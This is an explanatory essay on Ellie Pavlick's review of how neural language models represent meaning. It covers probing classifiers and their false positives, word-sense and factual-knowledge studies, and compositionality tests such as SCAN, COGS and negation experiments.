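# Ellie Pavlick's Review "Semantic Structure in Deep Learning"

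## What the review covers and how it tests language models

*Semantic Structure in Deep Learning*, by Ellie Pavlick, is a review of how well neural language models capture the meaning of words and sentences. The *Annual Review of Linguistics* published it online on November 23, 2021, and in its 2022 volume. Pavlick is a computer scientist at Brown University, with a second post there in cognitive and psychological sciences. She works on computational models of semantics, the study of linguistic meaning.

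The article addresses linguists, especially those who study meaning. By 2021 deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, had come to dominate computational linguistics. The developers of these models had commercial applications in mind, and few had engaged with semantic theory. That made it hard to tell whether the models were getting better at modeling meaning or only at memorizing which words occur together. Pavlick wanted linguists to help answer this question by treating the models as possible theories of semantics and testing what follows from them.

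The review covers evidence about word meaning, knowledge of the world, and composition, which is how the meanings of words combine into the meaning of a sentence. In each area, Pavlick presents both favorable and unfavorable studies and then gives a judgment, which is mostly positive for word meaning and factual knowledge and mostly negative for composition. The article leaves out grounding, the connection between words and the things they are about. The journal's 2021 volume already had a companion piece on sentence structure, *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, in which Linzen and Baroni (2020) concluded that neural networks learn a surprising amount of syntax but fall short of human competence.

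### Building up from words

Older and newer models both start from the distributional hypothesis, which holds that the contexts in which people use a word define its meaning. The linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed this in the 1950s. A context could in principle be a scene or an emotion, but in practice it is nearly always the neighboring words, because text is easy to collect.

A distributional semantics model turns the hypothesis into arithmetic. It gives each word a vector, a list of numbers, in which each number counts how often the word occurs near some other word (within two words of it, say). Here are invented counts for three words and three contexts:

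| | fed | stroked | parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| dog | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two such vectors, multiplies their matching entries, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. With counts like these, 1 means that two words appear across the contexts in the same proportions, and 0 means that they share no contexts. For cat and dog, the products add up to 6×4 + 4×6 + 0×0 = 48. Each vector has length √52, so the similarity is 48/52, or about 0.92. Cat and car overlap only under "stroked", so their similarity is 4/(√52 × √82), or about 0.06. The counts place cats close to dogs and far from cars without anyone having supplied facts about animals.

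A real vocabulary has many thousands of words, so count vectors are very long and mostly zeros. Word embeddings are shorter, denser vectors that approximate the same information. Researchers make them by compressing the table of counts or by training a neural network to predict words from their neighbors. People can no longer interpret the individual numbers, but embeddings do better than raw counts on many tasks. Models of this kind have matched human judgments of similarity and priming effects, in which one word speeds up a person's response to a related one.

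Sentences are harder to represent than words. A distributional semantics model works bottom-up, combining word vectors with an explicit rule. The simplest rule is addition. If dog is still (4, 6, 0), and we make up the vectors (2, 0, 0) for bites and (3, 2, 4) for man, then "dog bites man" adds up to (9, 8, 4). "Man bites dog" has the same sum because order doesn't affect addition, so the sum can't show who bit whom.

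Some researchers devised richer rules for combining word vectors. One rule treats a noun as a vector and an adjective as a matrix, a grid of numbers that transforms the noun's vector, much as a function applies to its argument in formal semantics. But sentences of different lengths and structures then get representations of different sizes and shapes. In practice, simply adding the word vectors worked better, even though addition ignores word order. Pavlick judges that this line of work never produced a usable language system outside toy settings.

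### Starting from whole sentences

The newer models reverse this order. Engineers train a network to process whole sentences, and it develops representations of words, and any grammar it learns, as by-products. Pavlick calls these models sentence encodings and their approach top-down. Early ones encoded each sentence as a single fixed-length vector. InferSent, from 2017, learned to do this by training on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

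From 2018, pretrained language models took over. They are trained to predict missing words across a large body of text. Engineers can then reuse a model for another task, such as answering questions, often after training it further on that task, which is called fine-tuning. Three of these models recur in the review.

ELMo came first. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) trained a network on text read both left to right and right to left, and used its internal states as word vectors. The sentence "The black cat chased the brown cat" contains two tokens, or occurrences, of the type, or vocabulary item, "cat". Older models use static embeddings, with one vector per type, so both occurrences of "cat" get the same vector. ELMo's embeddings are contextualized, because it computes a new vector for each token from the entire sentence. Adding these vectors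 to existing systems improved on the best previous scores on six language tasks.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced BERT months later. They hid 15% of the tokens in a text and trained the network to restore them from the words on both sides, like filling the gap in "The ___ purred loudly". They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the source. BERT is a transformer, a network in which each position in a sentence can use information directly from every other position. Its larger version has 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is also a transformer, but it predicts each next word from the words before it. It has 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many.

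The models in the review date from 2018 to 2021, and findings about them may not hold for the far more capable systems of 2026. Pavlick said at the time that the conclusions might need revision, for two reasons. First, larger models tended to do better, but nobody had run the controlled experiments needed to tell whether their representations differ in kind from those of smaller models or whether they just have more room for memorized patterns. Second, fine-tuning makes a network's top layers specialize in the new task and lose linguistic information, so the same experiment could give different results if the model were trained differently.

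### Three kinds of test

Linguists, philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about what semantic structure is, so researchers who test language models for it accept different kinds of evidence. Pavlick sorts their methods into three groups.

Benchmark tasks are standardized tests that many research groups use to compare systems. A typical one is natural language inference. Given "The pianist sold her house", a model should accept "The pianist once owned a house" and reject "The pianist has never owned a house". On MultiNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, Devlin and colleagues reported 86.7% accuracy for BERT, 4.6 points above the previous best. Few researchers take such a score as proof of understanding, but many take rising scores as a sign that the representations have improved in some way. The scores can mislead because the test items come from the same source as the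 training items, so shortcuts that work on one also work on the other. For example, if "sleeping" occurs more often in a collection's false sentences than in its true ones, a model can raise its score by rejecting sentences that contain the word.

Targeted evaluations are designed to rule out the shortcuts by using controlled examples that isolate one linguistic feature. Linzen and Baroni describe a classic test from syntax in which the experimenter gives a model the words "The length of the forewings" and checks whether it assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "are". In ordinary text, the nearest noun is usually the subject, so this shortcut usually produces the right verb form. For that reason, one early network's overall accuracy of more than 99% is weak evidence that it had learned agreement. Its 82% accuracy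 on sentences with as many as four misleading nouns is better evidence. Tests of meaning often compare probabilities in the same way. Others use pairs of sentences for natural language inference in which the answer depends on the feature under study, such as a single "not".

Both of these methods evaluate a model by its output. Researchers can instead examine the model's internal vectors with a probing classifier. They train this small classifier to predict a linguistic feature from the vectors of an already trained model. If the classifier succeeds on words and sentences that were not in its own training data, they say that the model "encodes" the feature.

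### Inside a probe

One feature a probe can test for is "agent of the verb", which in a sentence about helping is the one who helps. Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues (2018) built a probe for this feature in *Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations*.

1. A program generated thousands of sentences from a small stock of nouns and verbs and recorded the agent of each verb. The professor is the agent in "the professor helped the student" and equally in "the student was helped by the professor", so position in the sentence does not give the answer away.
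2. The experimenters ran each sentence through a finished encoder and stored the resulting vector of 2,400 numbers. The encoder was frozen: nothing in the later steps altered it.
3. To each vector they attached a code for one noun, a code for one verb, and the correct answer to the question whether that noun is the agent of that verb.
4. They trained a small neural network on 4,000 of these items to give the answer.
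5. They tested it on 1,000 new items. The noun–verb pairs in the test had not occurred in training, so the classifier could not get by on having memorized that professors help.

Guessing would score 50%. Averaged word vectors, which contain no information about word order, scored 51.3%, which confirmed that the sentences held no accidental clues. The best encoder reached only 63.7%, and InferSent did no better than chance, at 50.1%. But when the question was only whether the noun came before the verb, the four sentence encoders scored between 86% and 93%, so they had kept word order but lost most of the information about who did what to whom.

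Contextualized vectors did far better. In *What do you learn from context?* (2019), Tenney, Xia and colleagues, including Pavlick, gave a probe only the vectors for a verb and one phrase, such as "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", and had it name the phrase's role. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision with completeness and has a maximum of 100. On the core roles, such as agent and patient (the one acted on), the score rose from 73.6 with ELMo's context-free word vectors to 92.6 with its full ones. With the larger BERT, it rose from 76.3 with context-free vectors to 94.6 with full ones. Since the probe had no access to the other words of the sentence, the extra information must have come from the contextualized vectors.

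### Why probes give false positives

Pavlick warns in a single sentence that probes are prone to false positives. The warning deserves more discussion, because much of the review's favorable evidence comes from probes, and they can mislead in several ways.

A probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how easily this happens. They made a nonsense version of part-of-speech tagging by randomly assigning one of the 45 tags to each word type, so that "cat", for example, might get tag 17 wherever it occurs. A probe can succeed at this version only by memorizing which tag goes with each word. On ELMo's vectors, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the nonsense one. A linear probe, which only weighs and adds up the numbers in the vector, scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The linear probe's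 high score on the real task is much better evidence about ELMo, because that probe is worse at memorizing. When the other probe's hidden layer was shrunk from 1,000 units to 10, it still scored 97.2% on real tags, but its score on random ones fell to 80.6%. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring the probe's effort directly, by how compactly one can transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the vectors. A feature that takes a complicated probe to extract then gets a worse score.

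A classifier can also score well by exploiting patterns in the test sentences, even when the sentence vector doesn't encode the property being tested. Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested whether a sentence vector reveals which of two words came first. Averaged word vectors scored 70% against a baseline of 50%, although averaging destroys word order. Ettinger and colleagues attributed this to the tendency of some words to precede others in the language as a whole, which a classifier can exploit without any information about their order in the particular sentence. They generated their own sentences by program to rule out such effects.

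Even when the vectors do contain the information, it may not come from training. Tenney and colleagues replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word layer with random ones, and the network still outperformed the context-free vectors. They estimated that the learned weights account for a little over 70% of ELMo's gain over those vectors. The rest comes from the architecture, which mixes neighboring words even when its weights are random.

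The most far-reaching problem is that a model may contain information without using it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to the procedure, because the probe is trained separately from the model and the probing experiment no longer involves the model's original task. He cites work in which researchers trained models on data where a property never varied and so could not help with the task, yet probes could still recover that property from the models. A probe that successfully identifies the agent therefore does not show that the model uses information about the agent when it draws an inference.

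Five years later, probing is still used, but in a narrower role. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses, which researchers should then test by causal intervention (changing or removing part of the model's internal state and checking whether the output changes). They recommend routinely using control tasks and choosing the simplest probe that is adequate. They also caution against reading too much into a probe's failure, because the probe may be too weak to find information that is there.

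## Word meaning and knowledge of the world

Pavlick asks whether models such as BERT contain a lexicon and finds the evidence "more positive than negative". The evidence that they capture knowledge of the world is also mostly positive for common sense and encyclopedic facts, but not for numbers.

### From occurrences to a vocabulary

A lexicon lists each word once, with whatever meaning it has outside any particular sentence. Static embeddings have this form, but BERT's embeddings vary with context, so anyone who wants a lexicon from BERT has to construct one.

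To get a single vector for each word, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, sampled up to 100 sentences containing the word and ran them through BERT. They then averaged the vectors at the word's position across the sentences and across several of the network's layers. They did this for the 100,000 most frequent words in each of six languages, and compared the averaged vectors with fastText, a widely used set of static embeddings, on tests designed for static vectors. In the similarity test, the cosine between two words' vectors should track people's ratings of how alike the words are. In the analogy test, subtracting the vector for "king" from the vector for "queen" and adding "man" should give a vector whose nearest word is "woman". In a third test, a classifier has to recognize relations such as synonymy from a pair of vectors.

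The best averaged vectors beat fastText on similarity in English, Finnish and Chinese (though not in Russian), on English analogies, and on relations in both languages tested. FastText did better overall on two tasks that involve matching words across languages. The comparison is not quite fair, since the two kinds of vectors came from different training texts. Ten sentences per word worked almost as well as 100, so a few occurrences are enough to capture something stable about a word. Most of this information was in the lower layers. In English, the correlation with human similarity ratings was 0.51 for vectors from the first layer and 0.39 for vectors from the twelfth and last layer.

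However, averaging could hide a lot of disorder. In *What do you mean, BERT?*, Mickus, Paperno and colleagues (2019) measured how far each token, or individual occurrence of a word, lay from the average vector of its own type and from the nearest average of any other type. They calculated a score by subtracting the first distance from the second and dividing by the larger of the two. If an occurrence of "cat" is 4 units from the average "cat" and 3 units from the average "dog", its score is (3 − 4)/4 = −0.25. A negative score means that the token is closer to another word's average than to its own. They found that 25.9% of all tokens had negative scores, and that one type in ten had only negative scores.

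A linguist would want some scatter, because a word with several senses should not have the same vector in every use. Words with more dictionary definitions did score lower. But many occurrences of single-sense words also had negative scores, and Mickus and colleagues traced part of the problem to BERT's training. To distinguish the two passages in each training example, the network adds one fixed vector to every word of the first and a different one to every word of the second. Part of this addition remains in the output, so the vectors for "dog" in a first passage and "dog" in a second differ for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning.

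The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mickus and colleagues used only the last layer, which Vulić and colleagues found to be a poor source of information about word types. When Mickus and colleagues averaged the token vectors for each type, they also got good results, with a correlation of 0.705 with human similarity ratings, against 0.669 for word2vec, an older static model. So a usable lexicon can be recovered from BERT, but the vectors for individual occurrences match it only loosely.

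BERT's word vectors also sort only loosely by sense. *How does BERT capture semantics?* (Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher, 2020) used sentences that annotators had labeled with senses from WordNet, a hand-built dictionary and map of word relations. For "was", "one" and "is", a linear classifier separated the two most common senses with an average accuracy between 74% and 89%, depending on how far the researchers had compressed the vectors. The senses therefore occupy different regions, but they do not form separate clusters. The best of five clustering methods scored 0.457 for agreement with WordNet, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The researchers considered 0.7 the minimum for a significant overlap.

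Yenicelik and colleagues give the example of "arms", for which the method found four clusters. One contained the arms race, which a dictionary would also put under a separate sense. The other three contained a woman's handcuffed arms, arms that swoop someone up for a kiss, and the robotic arms of a space shuttle. Yenicelik and colleagues treat these three as one sense split by sentiment (scared, loving and confident). A lexicographer might well give the robotic arms a sense of their own, but the other two differ mainly in mood and situation.

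Pavlick replies that nobody yet knows whether such splits are "a feature or a bug". They show that BERT's lexicon differs from WordNet's, but people may not store words the way WordNet does either. If the model's representation of a token includes sentiment, that suggests people's representations might too. Psychologists could test this by checking, for instance, whether reading about a loving pair of arms speeds up a reader's response to another loving pair more than to a handcuffed pair. In some comparisons made by 2021, similarities computed from contextualized vectors already correlated well with people's judgments. For example, the bank of a river was further from a financial bank than chicken the animal was from chicken the meat.

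This is a fair answer on sentiment. It does not cover the shift caused by sentence position, which corresponds to no difference in meaning and which Pavlick also considers an undesirable artifact of training. The positive verdict also still depends partly on experiments that linguists had not yet run.

### Who did what to whom

A verb's entry in the lexicon should include its argument structure, meaning the roles it assigns and the sentence patterns it allows. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested roles with 88 sentence openings from a psycholinguistic experiment. People asked to continue "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___" tend to offer "served". Swapping "customer" and "waitress" makes "served" a strange choice. The larger BERT gave the verb a higher probability in the appropriate opening than in the reversed one 86.4% of the time, compared with about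 50% expected from a model that doesn't distinguish roles.

This is the 86% that the review reports, but the margins were often tiny. When Ettinger required a lead of at least 0.01 in probability, the figure fell to 43.2%. For comparison, the share of people who choose the verb differs between the two openings by 0.233 on average. BERT's first choice matched the most popular human answer in only 13.6% of cases. In the restaurant example, its first choice was "served" in both orders, though with a much lower probability in the reversed version. People are not perfectly sensitive to the order either. The brain's electrical response about 400 milliseconds after a word normally reflects how unexpected the word is, and this response to "served" was similar in both orders. People's answers differ between the two orders when they have time to think.

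Earlier models did worse. Pavlick reports that in two studies by Ettinger and colleagues, probes identified the agent from fixed-length sentence embeddings with accuracies in the mid-60s, against a 50% baseline. The probes that Tenney and colleagues applied to ELMo and BERT were far more successful, which is a large part of why Pavlick is optimistic.

The evidence available in 2021 was mixed on whether models learn which sentence patterns a verb allows. English speakers can say either "she will spray the wall with paint" or "she will spray paint onto the wall", and "load" allows the same two patterns. In work Pavlick describes, Thrush and colleagues (2020) taught BERT invented verbs in one pattern and tested them in the other, which BERT could not have seen with those verbs during its original training. Overall, BERT gave the valid alternations significantly higher probabilities than the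 invalid ones. Kann and colleagues (2019), using a less standard encoder and a different task, found performance at chance for several classes of verbs. Pavlick says that the differences in design make the results hard to compare. The results may not even conflict, because a model can favor valid patterns overall and still fail on particular classes of verbs.

Newer research compares models with the brain. In *When word order matters* (2025, revised version published by *eLife* in May 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned 30 people while they read 108 sentences. The sentences came in six families, each built from much the same words. One family began with "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". A swapped version would use almost the same words to describe a different event, in which the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

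The researchers calculated how similar each pair of sentences was in the pattern of brain activity and in each model's representation. They then asked whether the two sets of similarities rose and fell together. Across all pairs, every model showed a positive correlation with the brain's language areas, which is unsurprising, since most pairs had few words in common and vocabulary alone could separate them. The 918 pairs within families were the real test:

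| Representation of the sentence | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Separate word vectors for each role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The ratings in the last column came from 502 other people, who judged how similar in meaning the sentences in each pair were. On both measures, the transformers did better than averaged word vectors but worse than the model that kept a separate vector for each role, such as agent or patient. The transformers overestimated the similarity of swapped sentences.

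This counts against the idea that a transformer's summary of a sentence is organized like a human reader's. But as Fodor and colleagues say, it does not show that transformers lack information about roles. When they asked GPT-4 to rate the sentence pairs directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any representation in the table. The most successful of the four also relied on GPT-4 to work out who played which role. The brain data warrant caution too, because the correlations are small and people's own similarity ratings correlated with the brain activity at close to zero. The researchers found this last result surprising and could only partly explain it. The five transformers, which included ERNIE 2.0 and an OpenAI embedding model, were also not the strongest systems of 2026.

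### Facts and misleading cues

Research on factual knowledge in language models began with fill-in-the-blank prompts. In a study that Pavlick calls seminal, Petroni and colleagues (2019) gave models prompts such as "Dante was born in ___" and compared their answers with knowledge bases, which store facts explicitly as triples such as (Dante, born in, Italy). The models' top answer was often right less than 20% of the time, but the best knowledge bases that programs could extract from text did no better, and nobody had designed the language models to store facts.

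BERT scored higher on tests of common sense. In Ettinger's test, it gave the true ending of every affirmative sentence a higher probability than the false one, such as "bird" over "tree" after "A robin is a ___". The correct category was always among its five most likely words, but ranked first less than half the time. All the errors were repetitions such as "A daisy is a daisy", which is true but uninformative. In work that Pavlick cites, other researchers used probes to test whether an object's vector contains information about properties that people seldom mention, such as that a zebra stands upright. Median accuracy was around 80% for BERT, nearly twice that for static embeddings.

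But small changes to a prompt could undo such successes. BERT still answered "bird" when "not" was added to "a robin is a ___", and changing the prompt to "robins are ___" also caused errors. When Kassner and Schütze (2020) put an irrelevant word before a prompt, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT answered "talk" instead of "fly". A model could also complete "___ is the capital of Rhode Island" correctly but fail on "Rhode Island's capital is ___". Ravichander, Hovy and Suleman (2020) studied such category relations in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* and concluded that a high probing score does not mean that BERT understands a concept or will apply it consistently.

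Pavlick replies that these experiments test word meaning and composition together. Semanticists have long distinguished the system that gives words their meanings from the system that combines those meanings in a sentence. Before neural models, researchers judged a store of knowledge by whether it connected the right things by the right relations, and no one expected it to handle "not" or a stray "Talk?". BERT might link robins to birds correctly and still mishandle the sentence used to test that link. The errors would then be evidence about the models' ability to compose meanings, which Pavlick already judges harshly.

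The reply works well for misleading cues but is less convincing against Cao and colleagues (2021), whose experiments Pavlick also reports. They found that a model's predictions followed the distribution of answers in its training data, whatever the correct answers in the test were, and stayed largely the same when the experimenters hid the entity the question was about. If a model answers "London" to "Dickens lived in ___" and gives the same answer with "Dickens" blanked out, its correct answer is no evidence that it links Dickens to London, because the rest of the sentence was enough to produce it. This objection concerns whether the model encodes the fact at all, so separating knowledge from sentence processing does not remove it.

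### Facts a model encodes but does not state

Defending the reply would require finding a correct answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. Pavlick's lab did this with questions in several languages. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, on 2,862 prompts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish about facts such as the main religion of Thailand. The model gave the correct answer in the language of the question in only 21.3% of cases.

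The researchers then inspected the layers in between with the logit lens. A language model converts its final internal vector into a probability for each word in its vocabulary, and the logit lens applies the same conversion to the vectors of earlier layers. This shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. When Llama answered a Japanese question correctly, the English answer typically became the most probable around layer 21, and the Japanese one overtook it only in the last few layers. The model seemed to retrieve the fact in English and then translate it.

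In 21.7% of the wrong answers, the correct English word ranked first in the middle of the network, but the correct word in the target language never did. In these errors, which make up about 17% of all cases, the model encoded the fact but did not output it. In the other 78.3% of errors, neither word ranked first.

Llama translated single words well when explicitly told to, with 56.1% accuracy, so Lu and colleagues next changed its internal state while it answered factual questions. They took its average state on translation prompts, subtracted its average state on factual prompts, and added the difference at layer 21. This raised the share of correct English answers that came out correctly in the target language from 39.56% to 67.74%.

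A second intervention addressed the larger group of errors. The researchers averaged the model's internal states on prompts that began with five worked examples, and added this average at an early layer when the model answered a question without examples. The correct English answer then appeared more often. The added vector was an average over ten kinds of facts and several languages, so it could hardly have contained a specific fact such as the religion of Thailand. The extra correct answers must have drawn on information already in the network. Together, the two interventions raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average, and by 37.6 points in the language with the lowest scores.

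These results support Pavlick's distinction more directly than anything in the review, since they show correct content inside the model alongside incorrect output. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports compatible findings from ten languages. The representations of the subject and the relation are shared between languages, while the step that extracts the answer is specific to each. But Lu and colleagues tested one model on ten relations, and they repaired failures of translation and recall, not the kind of failure that "Talk?" provokes. The interventions also did not recover every missing answer, perhaps because some facts are absent from the model. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the more often a fact occurs in the training text, the likelier a model is to recall it. In Russian, recall was nearly perfect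 for facts that occurred more than 1,000 times. Rare facts may be missing from the network or merely hard to retrieve, and recall accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

### Numbers

In 2021, Pavlick judged the results on numbers to be better than one might have expected but negative overall. Probes could pick out the largest number in a short list from the vectors for the numerals, though they often did this better with static embeddings than with BERT. They failed on numbers outside the range used in training. Other researchers could not reproduce the probes' success with spelled-out numbers and values above 100. Embeddings distinguished three from a thousand but not three from four. BERT did badly on prompts such as "a bird usually has ___ legs".

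This is now out of date as a guide to what language models can do in mathematics. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the subject, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. A mathematician at Anthropic had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

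The 2021 experiments, however, tested whether the vectors for "three", "four" and "a thousand" reflect the order and spacing of the numbers. Proving a theorem does not show that they do, because a model can manipulate symbols correctly, or write a program to do its arithmetic, without a vector for "four" that lies neatly between those for "three" and "five". Researchers would have to examine a current model's vectors to find out how it represents number words.

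## Composition: systematicity, negation and phrases

Pavlick reports a consensus that models are "not compositional (or at least not compositional enough)". Researchers have no standard test of composition, so Pavlick looks at how models handle new arrangements of familiar words, the word "not", and short phrases.

### New arrangements of familiar words

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" must also understand "Mary loves John", since both sentences use the same words and the same rules. They called this property systematicity. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested neural networks for it with SCAN, a small artificial language of commands. A network reads a command and writes out the actions, so "turn left and jump twice" becomes LTURN JUMP JUMP. SCAN has 13 words,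 six actions and 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, on some of the commands and tested them on others. They repeated this with four ways of choosing what to hold out:

| Held out of training | Example of a test command | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | jump opposite right after walk around right thrice | 99.8% |
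| Commands that need more than 22 actions | jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice | 20.8% |
| Every combination containing "turn left" | jump right and turn left twice | 90.3% |
| Every combination containing "jump" | jump twice | 1.2% |

A network can't pass any of these tests by memorizing whole commands, because no test command occurs in training. But it can pass the random test by joining pieces it has already seen. For example, each half of the command in the first row occurs in 83 training commands.

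The scores in the last two rows are 89 points apart, although in both cases the network was trained on one command only by itself, along with every combination of the other verbs. The action LTURN also appears in the translations of other commands, such as "walk left" (LTURN WALK), so the network was trained to produce it alongside other actions. JUMP appeared only as the translation of "jump". One of the networks had not learned that "jump" is the same kind of word as "run". Its vector for "run" was close to its vector for "look", with a cosine of 0.73, while the nearest neighbor of "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15.

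Accuracy improved gradually with more examples. After training on eight combinations with "jump", the best network translated 38.3% of the others correctly, and after 32 it translated 88.4%. A learner who had grasped the rule for "twice" would not need 32 examples to apply it to a new verb. Oddly, one network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily require strong generalization. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake and Baroni also criticized their first design in a follow-up with João Loula. They built new tests from words that had already appeared in combination during training and found considerably more evidence of systematic behavior, but they still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

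Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the question closer to English. Their networks had to translate sentences into logical formulas. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), which says that there is a cat and that it is the agent of a smiling event. On new sentences of familiar kinds, the networks scored 96–99%. On sentences that put familiar words or phrases into new positions, the averages ranged from 16% to 35%. The transformer had the highest average, but its results varied enormously from case to case:

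| Seen in training | Tested on | Transformer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verb in the active | The same verb in the passive | 99% |
| Common noun as object | The same noun as subject | 87% |
| Common noun as subject | The same noun as object | 31% |
| "The cake on the plate" as object | Phrases of this type as subject | 0% |
| Up to two levels of "Emma said that Noah knew that ..." | Three or more levels | 0% |

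The transformer could often put a known word into a known sentence pattern, but could not build a new pattern. Some of the failures have less to do with meaning than with the training data and scoring. The transformer saw each critical word in only one training example. With 100 examples, its average score rose from 35% to 63%, but it got no better at building new patterns. The scoring also required an exact match, so an output missing only its last parenthesis counted as a complete failure. *ReCOGS* (2023) reports that incidental details of the notation greatly affect scores, and challenges the test's validity as a measure of whether models can interpret sentences.

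A third experiment kept the logical words and replaced the rest with nonsense. "All blickets wug" contradicts "Some blickets don't wug", whatever "blickets" and "wug" mean. Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell (2020), in *Probing Linguistic Systematicity*, trained four networks to identify the logical relation between two sentences in an artificial language. The networks scored between 93% and 96% with known nouns and verbs. Pavlick says their accuracy on nonsense words was still in the 80s.

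For sentence pairs that share the same nonsense words, the scores averaged 82% across the four networks and seven logical relations. When one sentence was the exact negation of the other, however, the networks' scores ranged from 24% to 91%. With about nine times as much training data, the overall average rose to 92%, and the range for exact negations narrowed to 74% to 86%.

Pavlick suggests that the networks may have failed to recognize the nonsense words as nouns and verbs, rather than failed to apply the rules. This is plausible because the experimenters gave each word a random vector that training never adjusted. But the same words appeared in all seven relations, so their unfamiliarity can't fully explain why exact negations were so much harder.

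### What models do with "not"

A model can register a negation without drawing the right conclusion from it. Ettinger and colleagues tested whether sentence vectors encode negation, using sentences such as "the professor is not actually helping the student who is totally sleeping". A probe had to tell from the vector that "help" is negated and "sleep" is not. The extra adverbs kept "not" from always appearing next to its verb. Pavlick reports accuracies in the high 90s for most of the encoders, although Ettinger and colleagues acknowledged that other cues might have helped.

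Critics have called this task more syntactic than semantic. To pass, a model has to record in its sentence vector which verb "not" belongs to, but it doesn't have to treat "the professor is helping the student" as false.

In Ettinger's test of category knowledge, BERT never gave the true ending the higher probability when "not" was added to sentences such as "A robin is a ___". In the human experiment that supplied the materials, people's early brain responses also favored "bird" with or without "not". But people then recognize that "a robin is not a bird" is false, while BERT's predictions include no such second stage.

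BERT did much better on sentences that a person might say. After "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", for instance, the true ending is "easy" and the false one is "difficult". The larger BERT preferred the true ending in all the natural negative sentences, but in none of the less natural ones. Pavlick cites this as evidence that artificial test sentences are a poor guide to how models handle real language. She describes the natural sentences as based on real corpora, but psychologists wrote them for an experiment.

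Ettinger attributes this to BERT's training data, where statements like the natural ones are probably more frequent. People often have reason to write that quitting isn't easy, but hardly ever that a robin is not a tree. BERT's other predictions support this explanation. Its five most likely endings for the smokers sentence included both "easy" and "difficult", and it predicted "romantic" in both the affirmative and negated sentences about a fast food dinner on a first date. BERT seems to have learned which negative statements are common without learning how "not" changes a statement's truth. The comparison is small, though, with only 16 items in the supplementary set.

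*Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) tested InferSent, the older encoder trained on natural language inference, on comparisons. Given "The woman is more cheerful than the man", for example, InferSent should accept "The man is not more cheerful than the woman" and reject "The woman is not more cheerful than the man". Pavlick reports 50% accuracy and calls it better than random, since InferSent chooses among three answers and guessing would score 33%.

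That comparison is too generous. The two candidate sentences contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order must give both the same answer and can't score above 50%. InferSent scored just over 50% on the two kinds of comparison without "not". On the kind with "not", it scored 45.2%, lower than the 49.0% for a classifier using averaged word vectors. InferSent's answers changed slightly with word order, so it was using some information beyond the individual words, but that information didn't help much.

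Dasgupta and colleagues traced the failure to InferSent's training data, in which 58.4% of the sentence pairs containing a negation were contradictions. A model could therefore do well by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. When they added 40,000 comparison pairs to the training data and retrained InferSent, it scored almost 100% on new comparisons and did no worse on its original task. So the network's design had not prevented it from learning the distinction. But the new test pairs followed the same templates as the added training pairs, so the result does not show that InferSent would handle "not" in other kinds of sentence.

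### Short phrases

A model should treat "average person" and "ordinary citizen" as having much the same meaning. Phrases with similar meanings often share words, so a model can seem to understand phrases in a test when it is only responding to shared vocabulary. Pavlick reports that when Yu and Ettinger (2020) controlled for this overlap, the similarity scores from BERT and related models correlated very weakly with people's judgments.

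Contextualized vectors are better than static ones at detecting when a phrase changes the meaning of a word in it, as "carry on" does with "carry". But they do badly at working out the unstated relation between the words in a compound, for example that olive oil is made from olives.

### How much the artificial tests prove

Pavlick objects that the strongest negative results come from artificial languages in which grammar determines meaning completely. People do not always draw inferences systematically either, even in controlled experiments, so a perfectly systematic model might be a poor model of human semantics. The tests also start with untrained networks, whereas a child learning a new verb already knows a good deal of language. There is evidence that pretraining gives networks useful inductive biases that their design alone does not.

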